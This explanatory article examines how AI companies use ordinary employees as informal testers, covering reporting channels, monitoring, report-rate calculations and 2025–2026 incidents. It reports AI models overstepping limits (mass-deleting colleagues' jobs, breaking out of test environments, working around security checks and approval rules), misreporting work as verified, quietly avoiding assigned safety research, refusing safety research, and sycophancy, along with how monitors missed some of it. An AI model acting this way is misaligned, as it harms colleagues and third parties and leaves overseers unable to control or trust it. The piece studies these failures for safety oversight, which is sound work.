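# Ordinary employees as informal testers of AI systems

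## What does it mean to use ordinary employees as testers?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models usually have their own employees use a new model at work before releasing it, and those employees sometimes see it misbehave in ways that planned tests missed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described one such case in April 2026. A researcher asked an early, unreleased version of Claude Mythos Preview to stop one job on a shared server, a test run that was no longer producing useful results. The model shut down every similar job anyone at the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful about this.

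The researcher wanted a job stopped, and the discovery was a by-product. Anthropic published the case in the model's system card, the document a developer issues with a model to describe its tests and known behaviour. The company does not say who first noticed the damage, which team the researcher worked on, or how the people training the model found out, although informal testing by employees depends on such details.

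### Who the testers are

A rank-and-file employee is anyone at an AI company who is not a safety tester and does not decide on releases. The label covers accountants, lawyers and most engineers. It does not depend on skill, since an engineer who builds training software may understand a model better than the people whose job is to test it.

Dogfooding is the software industry's term for a company's staff using its own product in their daily work, usually before release. The word comes from Microsoft. According to GeekWire's *Eat your own dog food*, former Microsoft executive Paul Maritz credits the phrase to Jim Harris, an early head of sales, who liked to ask after a presentation whether the dogs would eat the dog food. Maritz was then running LAN Manager, a networking product with no customers and a strong rival in Novell. In 1988, the date The New Republic gives for the first recorded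 use, he emailed a colleague that they would have to "eat our own dogfood and test the product ourselves". Engineering leader Brian Valentine set up an internal server named "dogfood", and the word spread from there.

Maritz was short of users, so Microsoft's staff stood in for customers. Employees' ability to stand in for customers is still the main strength of the practice, and it depends on who takes part. John D. Cook (2013) argued that a company is dogfooding its consumer software only if people in sales and accounting use it as well as the developers, and that even then it still needs usability tests with outsiders. The same reasoning applies to AI models, because someone who helped build a model knows roughly what it can do and may avoid its weaknesses without thinking about it.

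At Anthropic, lawyers, marketers, designers and accounting staff test AI as well as engineers. Cloud Native Now's *How Anthropic Dogfoods On Claude Code* describes how they all use Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and run programs. An accountant can write out a routine in plain English (query this dashboard, run these queries, produce a spreadsheet), and the model carries it out. The tool runs on the latest research snapshots, which are copies of a model saved during its development, so employees can see changes in the model's behaviour before its public release.

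Employees can act as informal testers only after the company makes the model available for internal use, a step that AI companies call internal deployment. Anthropic used to take this step as soon as tests run during training suggested a snapshot was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour check before opening the model to general staff use in tools such as Claude Code. Even a model deployed widely within the company has no informal tester when it works alone. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, describes internal work both with and without human operators.

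### How informal testing differs from its neighbours

An evaluation is a planned, repeatable test of a model's abilities or behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, describes a typical example. An AI "investigator" probed the model in about 2,900 sessions, based on about 1,450 scenario descriptions, and a separate AI judge scored the results on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic puts each new model through a similar audit and uses the scores mainly to compare models. When an accountant runs into a problem with the same model at work, there is no score, and nobody may be able to reproduce the problem. But real work can expose failures that nobody thought to test for. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its evaluations had not captured.

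Red-teaming also happens before release, and often inside the company, but red-teamers are paid to provoke failures. During the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview, security specialists pressed the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and it refused. Anthropic also engages crowd workers through outside platforms for jobs that include adversarial testing. By contrast, a lawyer who gives the model a contract to review hopes it will work, and comes across a failure only when it interferes with the review.

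Bug bounties pay people for reporting flaws. An external bounty is open to people outside the company, and Anthropic lists one among the tests of Mythos 5's cybersecurity safeguards. An internal bounty rewards the company's own staff. The reward changes the activity somewhat, because employees who want it may start looking for failures deliberately, and they are then doing some red-teaming alongside their usual work.

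User feedback is most similar to employee feedback, and some of it comes through the same thumbs-down button. Customers also send emails and complain on social media. But most customers can use the model only after release, except for a few outside partners who try early versions. An employee's report can arrive while the company still has time to retrain the model or withhold it.

Companies also use software to check employees' sessions for misconduct by the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists rare cases in which the model worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Monitoring software caught these cases in the same internal deployment that staff reports come from, so the two sources are easy to confuse, but software can flag a session whose user saw nothing wrong.

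Informal testing differs from whistleblowing. A whistleblower takes evidence of danger or wrongdoing to an authority outside the company, such as a regulator. An employee who posts a strange output in an internal feedback channel hasn't accused anyone or told anyone outside the company.

### Findings and concerns

A finding is an observation about how the AI system behaves, while a concern is a complaint or worry about how the company or its people behave. People tend to call reporting either one "raising a safety issue." This confusion does harm because the two need different evidence and different people to judge them.

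The Mythos 5 system card describes an episode in which a member of staff asked the model to help merge a change into shared code. The change needed two approvals because an AI agent had written it, but would have needed only one under a person's name. In an earlier session, the model had left itself a note to always put the human's name on such work. It followed the note, and a permission check blocked it. This is a finding about the model that anyone with access can confirm from the session record, and fixing the problem is a job for engineers.

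Anthropic published that episode, but suppose an engineer at another company sees the same behaviour a week before a launch and tells a manager. The manager replies that the check worked, asks the engineer to drop the matter, and leaves it out of the summary for the executives who will approve the release. The engineer now has a concern about the manager's conduct as well as the original finding. The evidence for that concern is a conversation and an omission, which no session record will show. The manager cannot be the judge of it, and raising it is riskier for the engineer than reporting the finding, because it accuses someone who may control the engineer's next promotion.

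The manager might be right about the model. A company that receives many findings cannot investigate them all, so it has to triage them, which means sorting them by credibility and severity and assigning each one to someone. A refusal to act therefore doesn't prove misconduct, but the engineer cannot tell whether anyone weighed the finding before setting it aside.

Companies can provide routes for both kinds of report. A reporting channel is a defined route for raising findings or concerns, either by name or anonymously. For odd behaviour by its models, Anthropic relies on the thumbs-down button in its chat application and on feedback channels in Slack, a workplace messaging service. Channels like these work for the mislabelled code, but they are a poor place to report that one's manager kept something from the executives, particularly if the manager reads the channel. A dissent channel is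 a formal route for disagreeing with a decision and receiving a reasoned answer. In the invented case, someone would have to tell the engineer why the launch should go ahead anyway, and the engineer would learn from the answer whether the company had considered the finding or lost it.

### The four steps

A finding does no good until someone notices the behaviour, recognises it as a problem and reports it, and someone then acts on the report.

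Employees miss problems when they aren't looking closely, and a model that is usually right gives them reason to stop looking. Claude Code normally asks its user to approve any command that the user hasn't already allowed. Anthropic found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because almost every command is harmless and users have become less careful. Most users also let the tool make code changes and run simple commands without asking. The dead jobs on the shared server were conspicuous because other people lost work. But another early version of Mythos Preview posted internal technical material on a public web page, against its user's intent, and a person who receives a working link may well not check who else can open it.

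Employees can see a problem and still miss it if they take it for a quirk or their own mistake. The clearest theme in staff feedback on the final Mythos Preview was that the model kept pushing at a task when obstacles should have made it wait for a human. Anthropic thought this resembled a milder form of the reckless actions behind the model's most serious incidents, but a busy employee could easily mistake it for diligence. Sometimes employees need to be suspicious to notice a problem. Mythos 5 once wrote up a security flaw in a test report, and the user learned that it had never run the test only after asking whether there was any proof.

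Employees fail to report a finding when they have no time, do not know where to send it, assume a colleague has already reported it, or expect to suffer for it. That last expectation depends partly on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error, without punishment. Anthropic says its staff routinely report surprising behaviour, especially in the first few days with a new model, but gives no figures. If the habit does fade after those first days, staff will be less alert to failures that take weeks of use to appear.

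A report leads to no action if it reaches nobody in particular, or if the person who receives it wrongly sets it aside. Anthropic says it is more likely to assign a well-staffed team to a major problem, and less likely to investigate failures that are rarer and have no clear path to catastrophe. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but rare failures are also the ones that a planned test of limited size is most likely to miss, so they are where an employee's chance observation adds most. Anthropic has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch the behaviour of a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims or conduct depart from what its developers intended.

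Losses at the four steps compound. Suppose, for illustration, that employees notice half of the failures they encounter, recognise half of those, and report half of what they recognise, and that the company acts on half of the reports. Only one failure in sixteen then leads to action, although no single step looks disastrous. The company sees only what people report. Few reports might mean that the model behaves well or that employees have stopped looking, and the company cannot tell which from the number of reports alone.

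A second source of evidence could give a company a rough measure of how many mistakes its informal testers let through. Anthropic used Claude to search a sample of 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final Mythos 5 for clear mistakes. In 41 of those uses, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or verified when it was not. Some of these mistakes were impossible to overlook. One user, for example, ran a workflow that the model had called "verified end-to-end" and immediately got an error. Anthropic does not say how many of the other mistakes users caught or reported. A company could compare its users' reports with Claude's list to see what they had let through.

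## What does everyday internal use reveal that formal tests miss?

Everyday use puts a model through many more sessions than a planned test does, on tasks that no tester chose. How much this adds is less certain. Anthropic wrote in its early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the lesser problems it had seen in released models had generally appeared in its own tests first. Its example was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which sometimes wrote code to pass a particular test without solving the problem. In the closest thing to an exception, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused, for dubious reasons, to take part in safety research. Anthropic had not noticed these refusals itself and thought they were rare in ordinary use.

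Claude Mythos Preview offers better evidence of what people catch, because software was also checking most of its internal use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that the software found several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. The software did worse on two occasions when the model mass-deleted jobs from a computing cluster. Its first stage flagged both exchanges, but its second stage, which selects what a researcher will read, passed neither on. Anthropic thinks this was because the second stage concentrates on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. People easily notice lost work, but a false statement in a summary causes the reader no trouble until they rely on it.

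### From first access to a new evaluation

A company that wants to learn from internal use starts by limiting who gets the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its own staff first and then to a small set of customers. With a later, internal-only model it calls Model 2, it began in parts of the company where it had better controls. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes this step in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. The safety review before internal deployment is short and relies mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier snapshots of the model, so the first employees to use a new model are working with a version that nobody has fully tested.

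The model is then optional for a while before it becomes the default. At Anthropic this ramp-up usually takes several days or weeks, though this is not a strict rule. A slow ramp-up limits the damage a bad model can do and lets employees compare the new model with the previous one.

Employees report what they see through the thumbs-down button or in Slack. Pressing the button takes a second and points to one conversation, but someone else has to work out what was wrong. A Slack post takes longer to write, but colleagues can reply that the same thing happened to them, so the company learns that the problem isn't a one-off.

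At Anthropic, staff discuss the reported behaviour on Slack and decide how much effort to put into investigating it. If they investigate, Anthropic expects them to undo the damage, search for similar actions elsewhere, prevent a repeat in the short term, and later change the training. The search can make a single report very valuable, because investigators who know what to look for can count how often the behaviour appears in the logs.

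A finding can still be lost at triage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team had seen an agent (a model working on its own through a series of steps) using an improvised message board, and other agents accessing the internet without permission. It also reports that a security tool raised an alert about the message board on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In a letter to Anthropic about Anthropic's own incidents, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) noted OpenAI's acknowledgement that nobody had escalated the significance of the May sighting. People had noticed the behaviour weeks before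 the breach became public, and more noticing would not have helped. Triage can also go wrong when staff have to weigh an impression against good test scores, as happened before OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

The last step is to turn the incident into an evaluation. Investigators rebuild the situation in a simulation, run models through it many times and compare how often each one misbehaves. Anthropic did this after its security incidents of 2026, which involved capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The new test is a deliberately misconfigured exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. These rates are hard to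 interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

### The 25-person condition

Anthropic uses informal monitoring by its staff as part of a formal safety argument. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company argues that the model poses very little risk of sabotage, partly because many forms of monitoring give it a view of the model's behaviour. Anthropic says this claim about monitoring would be in doubt for a new model if fewer than 25 technical staff had "any meaningful visibility" into its behaviour in a setting where one of the report's risk pathways clearly applies. These pathways include a model deliberately doing poor work on safety research, and a model planting security holes in code for later models to use.

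Under this condition, Anthropic would need further investigation and evidence before applying the old argument to a new model if fewer than 25 technical staff had meaningful visibility into it. Meeting the threshold doesn't show that the model is safe. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the number or define meaningful visibility, and it counts only technical staff, so accountants and lawyers who use Claude Code don't count. But it does state something that would weaken its argument, which most descriptions of informal testing do not. The condition would matter most for a secret project, or for a model that a small team runs mainly through automated jobs.

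### OpenAI's pause

The fullest public account of internal use revealing what tests had missed is one OpenAI published on 20 July 2026. It concerns a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model.

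Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was working on a public benchmark and had been told to post its results only to Slack. It instead followed the benchmark's rules, which called for a public submission, and published the work after getting past a restriction that should have prevented this. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but several other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security check stopped it, it worked around the check and openly told the user it was doing so.

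OpenAI explains that its controls judged one action at a time. Each step in a long job can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved. Evaluations written for shorter jobs could also miss the problem, because a model that stops after a few minutes doesn't get far enough to show it.

The company paused internal access and used the failures it had observed to write new adversarial evaluations, which are tests designed to draw out bad behaviour. It found that improving the model on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long jobs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. A new monitor now follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

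Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal jobs in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a failed attempt, for no good reason, to access other employees' computing resources, which those employees might have considered more serious. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

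OpenAI does not say to what extent staff, rather than automated checks, spotted the original failures, how many people had access, or how long the pause lasted. The unwanted public submission happened during an internal evaluation, not during an employee's ordinary work. The episode is therefore good evidence that running a model on real tasks leads to situations that a fixed set of tests leaves out, but only weak evidence that employees notice them.

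The new arrangement gives employees a definite job, because a person has to look at each paused session. How well they do it will depend on how often the monitor is wrong, since frequent false alarms would make them careless. OpenAI made the monitor's first version deliberately cautious and has sensibly been tuning it to interrupt people less.

### Staff as customers

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs also ran Project Vend, in which a version of Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Employees persuaded it to give them discount codes. Metal cubes became popular with them, and Claude sold some at a loss. For a time, it told customers to send money to an account it had invented. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount in a shop where nearly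 every customer was on the staff, Claude said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

A test made up of single conversations would have missed that relapse, which appeared only because the same people kept coming back. Customers also had a reason to pay attention, since they had money at stake and could see the price of everything. But they knew the shop was an experiment, and many of them clearly enjoyed it. Their haggling was closer to red-teaming than to ordinary use, such as a lawyer having a contract reviewed, so a shop with ordinary customers might have gone wrong less often or in more mundane ways.

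### How many reports to expect

Whether a company hears about a rare behaviour depends on five quantities:

reports per day = employees × sessions per employee × chance of the behaviour per session × chance that the user notices it × chance that the user reports it

Suppose that 1,500 employees of a hypothetical company each run 10 sessions a day with a model that misbehaves in one session out of 10,000. The misbehaviour then occurs 1.5 times a day on average, or about 21 times in two weeks. If users notice it 10% of the time and report 20% of what they notice, the company can expect 0.03 reports a day, or 0.42 over the two weeks. Assuming that sessions are independent, the chance of no report in that time is e^(−0.42), or about 66%, and the chance of at least one is about 34%.

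If employees report 60% of what they notice, the expected number of reports rises to 0.09 a day and the chance of at least one in two weeks rises to 72%. Hiring another 3,000 people would have the same effect. So the things that keep employees from reporting, such as not knowing where to send a report, can matter as much as the number of employees.

| Illustrative case | Reports per day | Chance of at least one report in 14 days |
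|---|---|---|
| 1,500 staff, 1 in 10,000 sessions, 10% noticed, 20% reported | 0.03 | 34% |
| The same, with 60% reported | 0.09 | 72% |
| The same as the top row, but with only 2% noticed | 0.006 | 8% |
| The same as the top row, but with 25 staff | 0.0005 | 0.7% |
| 25 staff, and a behaviour in 1 of every 100 sessions | 0.05 | 50% |

These figures count all fourteen days as days of normal use. With ten working days, the top two results fall to 26% and 59%.

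The rows for 25 staff give some idea of what Anthropic's condition can and can't guarantee. A group that small has a fair chance of reporting a behaviour that occurs in one session in 100, but almost no chance of reporting one that occurs in one session in 10,000. Even if the 25 paid close attention, noticing the rarer behaviour half the times it occurred and reporting 90% of what they noticed, the chance of a report within two weeks would be only 15%.

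Planned tests can miss rare behaviour because they include too few sessions. The audit of Claude Mythos 5 ran to about 2,900 sessions, so it would have only a 25% chance of containing at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. But the audit's scenarios aim to provoke trouble, so they should produce more of it per session than everyday use does, and a judge scores every session. Everyday use therefore has the advantage mainly when a behaviour is rare and nobody has thought of a scenario that would provoke it.

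The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. Rare behaviours tend to cluster because particular tools or kinds of task trigger them, and the people who use the same tool are often on the same team. Suppose all 21 occurrences fall on one team with shared habits, with a 20% chance that its members report everything they notice and an 80% chance that they report nothing. The average number of reports stays the same, but the chance of at least one falls from 34% to about 18%. A company with a healthy overall reporting rate could still receive no reports from the one group that keeps running into the problem. Clustering can help after the first report, when colleagues who read it start to look for the same thing.

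### What employees do not see

Employees are a poor sample of the people who will eventually use the model, partly because much of their use at an AI company is programming. Some direct evidence comes from Anthropic, whose researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave to test whether their methods will catch it. In the exercise for Mythos Preview, the alignment audit did not detect the planted behaviour. The behaviour appeared under conditions that Anthropic considered plausible in real use, but nothing its staff were then doing with models would have triggered it. A new tool, or a new way of connecting the model to other software, could have changed that. The company's automated monitors did detect the behaviour, which suggests that monitoring offers some protection when the way people work changes.

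The difference grows after release because the model is used much more. If the public ran ten million sessions a day, again an illustrative figure, a behaviour found in one session out of 10,000 would occur a thousand times daily. Customers would encounter it within minutes of the launch, even if employees had reported no cases in their two weeks with the model.

Employees also stop reading what the model writes, though Anthropic's accounts of this differ. The report on Opus 4.6 found that most users of Claude Code let it change code without asking them. Two months later, Anthropic argued that its staff "do not blindly trust" Mythos Preview and usually review its work, because they know that it writes insecure code and overstates research results. Both can be true, since a person can let the model make changes without approval and still review the result. But the second argument depends on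 the model making frequent mistakes. As models improve, employees will have less reason to check the models' work and will be less prepared for the mistakes that remain.

Review also tends to come late. Mowshowitz recounts a case from the August risk report in which Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but quietly avoided inventing new ones. Staff discovered this three days later, when someone read the notebook of results by hand. Professional reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

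The largest gap is in work that no employee watches. Companies run evaluations and training automatically, many thousands of times, and read few of the results. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that its main monitoring system for internal use did not cover most evaluations, although the company logged most of them. It later learned that one of its models had broken into a real company's systems during a test, either that month or soon after.

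Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to an outside organisation's systems during an evaluation. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by the next day it had identified the three incidents, which involved six runs and three Claude models. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the access was open because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup.

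There is no public sign that anyone reported anything before the review. Anthropic mentions no warning from an employee, and says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open access. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August, Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had observed unusual activity before 23 July, and in September he wrote that its reply had not addressed the question. Based on what Anthropic has published, another company's disclosure prompted a deliberate search, which found the incidents.

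The July review also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software filtered them for signs of internet access, and Claude read the 9.2 million that remained. The search found no incidents of that severity beyond the four already known.

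Anyone who had read the transcripts at the time would have found ample evidence of the problem. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. In all four runs of the incident whose impact Anthropic considers most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but it continued. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or the network logs more thoroughly. Mowshowitz argues that this undermines the company's wider safety case, which assumes that Anthropic would notice if its models behaved very badly. He points out that it failed to notice these incidents for months and looked for them only because of events at OpenAI.

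His objection is a strong argument against relying on logs that nobody reads, but a weak one against informal testing by staff. The models had been instructed to attack something and were running without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Even an alert accountant working on a spreadsheet would probably never have seen it. Automated monitoring would not have solved the whole problem either. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, one type missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything in the exercise as unreal.

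The other large failure of 2026 involved the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, based on the August risk report, that these filters did not work on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors used the platforms to converse with models and rate their answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, published while the filters were off, counted real-time filters among the company's protections and rated the risk from known kinds of biological and chemical weapons as very low but not negligible. Anthropic has since raised its rating for that period to low.

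Anthropic used one of its models to review past traffic, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

It is not clear how Anthropic discovered the gap. Neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz, who both went through the August report in detail, says what led to the discovery or mentions a user complaint. The report does describe an outside tip in April 2026, but it concerned a separate problem on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get unauthorized access to models.

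It would not be surprising if none of the 50,000 had reported the missing filter. Most of them would never have asked a question that it should have blocked. Those who did got an answer, which looked normal, and a contractor hired to provoke dangerous answers would have counted it as a success. Even Anthropic's own teams, who had more reason to expect a filter, could have assumed that someone had switched it off for them. Users can report strange behavior, but a missing safeguard doesn't produce any. A routine check that the filter blocked a forbidden request on each platform could have found the fault in May 2025.

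## How much weight should an employee's impression carry?

An employee who thinks a new model is behaving oddly often has no proof, and sometimes cannot say what is odd about it. If the test results look fine, the company has to decide how much weight to give that impression. OpenAI later concluded that it had given its testers' impressions too little weight in April 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic instead used employees' impressions to help rule out a dangerous level of capability.

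### The GPT-4o release

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT application. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

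OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the review that the update had passed. Offline evaluations, which use prepared datasets instead of live users, covered areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations mostly tested for harm that a malicious user could do. In A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of people and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. In-house experts also talked to the model in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks".

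OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B tests suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of them named sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. The company had to choose between good results and the testers' vague unease, and it launched because the users who tried the model had responded well. It has since called this the wrong decision.

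The good A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests then judged it by the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such a test, whether or not its answers are good for users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the added reward had helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

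Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, and would block one on qualitative signals even when the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision. It also said it would sometimes run an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users could try a model and comment on it before launch.

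In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, software developer Simon Willison (2025) argued that the biggest mistake was letting the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about the others. If they complained every time, their complaint in April gave the company very little information.

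The testers were also experienced model designers, not rank-and-file employees. They knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. The case is a good reason to listen to designated testers, but it is much weaker evidence of how far to trust an ordinary employee, such as an accountant, who has the same vague feeling.

Google had received more specific warnings two years earlier, before it released its chatbot Bard to the public as an experiment in March 2023. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees who tried Bard had found its advice dangerous on topics such as landing a plane and scuba diving, and that one had called it "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. Bloomberg also reported that the head of Google's AI governance group had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard unready,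 though that manager said a group of senior leaders had made the decision. Anyone at Google could have checked the complaint about landing a plane by asking Bard the same question, whereas OpenAI's testers had given their colleagues nothing that specific to check.

### What a vague warning is worth

The value of a remark like "it feels off" depends on how often testers make it about releases that turn out to be fine. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this matters. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

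Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious flaw, and that testers say "off" about 60% of the flawed updates and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, 50 are flawed and 950 are sound. The testers object to 30 of the flawed ones and 95 of the sound ones, so 30 of the 125 updates they object to are flawed:

P(flaw | "off") = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 24%

Now suppose that the update also does well in an A/B test, and that 80% of flawed updates and 90% of sound ones do. The flawed ones do nearly as well because flattery pleases users. Of the 125 updates the testers objected to, 24 flawed and about 85 sound ones pass, so the chance of a flaw falls only to 22%.

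A good A/B test result is reassuring only if a flawed update would probably have failed the test. To bring the chance of a flaw back down to 5%, the test would have to let through only 15% of flawed updates. If users preferred the flattering version to an honest one, so that 95% of flawed updates passed, a good result would raise the chance of a flaw slightly, to 25%.

| Illustrative evidence | Chance of a serious flaw |
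|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 5% |
| Good A/B result alone | 4.5% |
| Testers say "off" | 24% |
| Testers say "off", good A/B result | 22% |
| The same, but these testers say "off" about 40% of sound updates | 7% |
| Testers have no complaint, good A/B result | 2% |

With a 22% chance of a flaw, the update is still probably sound, but delay makes sense if releasing a flawed update would do more than about 3.6 times as much harm as needlessly holding back a sound one. With the good A/B result alone, the threshold would be about 21 times. For a model that very many people consult about their personal lives, a few days' delay seems a small harm by comparison, although a company that expects a rival to launch first may disagree.

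The example treats the testers as a group with one opinion, but real testers disagree. Suppose instead that the 60% and 10% apply to each tester separately, and that three testers judge the update independently. If one says "off" and the other two say it is fine, the chance of a flaw after a good A/B result is about 5%, roughly what it would be without their opinions. OpenAI says that "some" testers felt uneasy, but not how many others tried the model and had no complaint. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how strong the warning was.

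A company can estimate these rates only if it records what testers said about each release and later compares their remarks with what happened. This is feasible for a small team that tries every model. It is much harder to do for an accountant who has made one complaint in two years, so the company would have to pool remarks from many such employees and estimate the rates for the whole group.

### Sixteen employees as reassurance

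Anthropic's survey was about Claude Opus 4.6 and a threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases its safeguards on what its models can do. A model crosses this threshold when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company must then make a detailed case that it has dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to show it was below the threshold.

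Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and better scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and organises its work). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of the five who gave positive answers had also given answers that were hard to reconcile with them, such as that the model probably could not handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16.

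The company surveyed employees because it thought that measuring the model's effect on real research might be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks. It called the survey an initial, qualitative attempt at this. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time it included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. It acknowledged that people who have used a model less are in a worse position to judge it.

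The respondents also gave useful detail. They said that the model lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Several thought it had the "raw power" for the job and was limited mainly by its tools and its grasp of context. They estimated that it raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. The wide range may reflect real differences between jobs, but it may also mean that people are bad at estimating their own productivity gains.

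METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that the "none out of 16" figure somewhat overstated the result. Being contacted might have pressured the five to change their answers, and METR could not tell how much without knowing more about the conversations. METR rated this as a minor issue and was more concerned that a small staff survey would not reliably catch a dangerous capability as it emerged. It recommended more rigorous ways of ruling out such capabilities, and believed it was still possible to build tests hard enough to do so.

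METR's later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR now saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard. But it had learned that one of them never directly answered the question again. This made "none" inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR also found problems with the survey's questions. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero, even though a 45% chance of crossing a serious threshold would be worrying. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the crucial question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't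 expect to see". METR thought this wording could nudge people towards a low estimate.

The selective follow-up matters even if nobody felt any pressure. Anthropic rechecked the five answers that suggested danger but not the eleven reassuring ones, so the follow-up could only lower the count of answers suggesting danger. Some of the eleven may also have misread the question, and the company had no way to find out.

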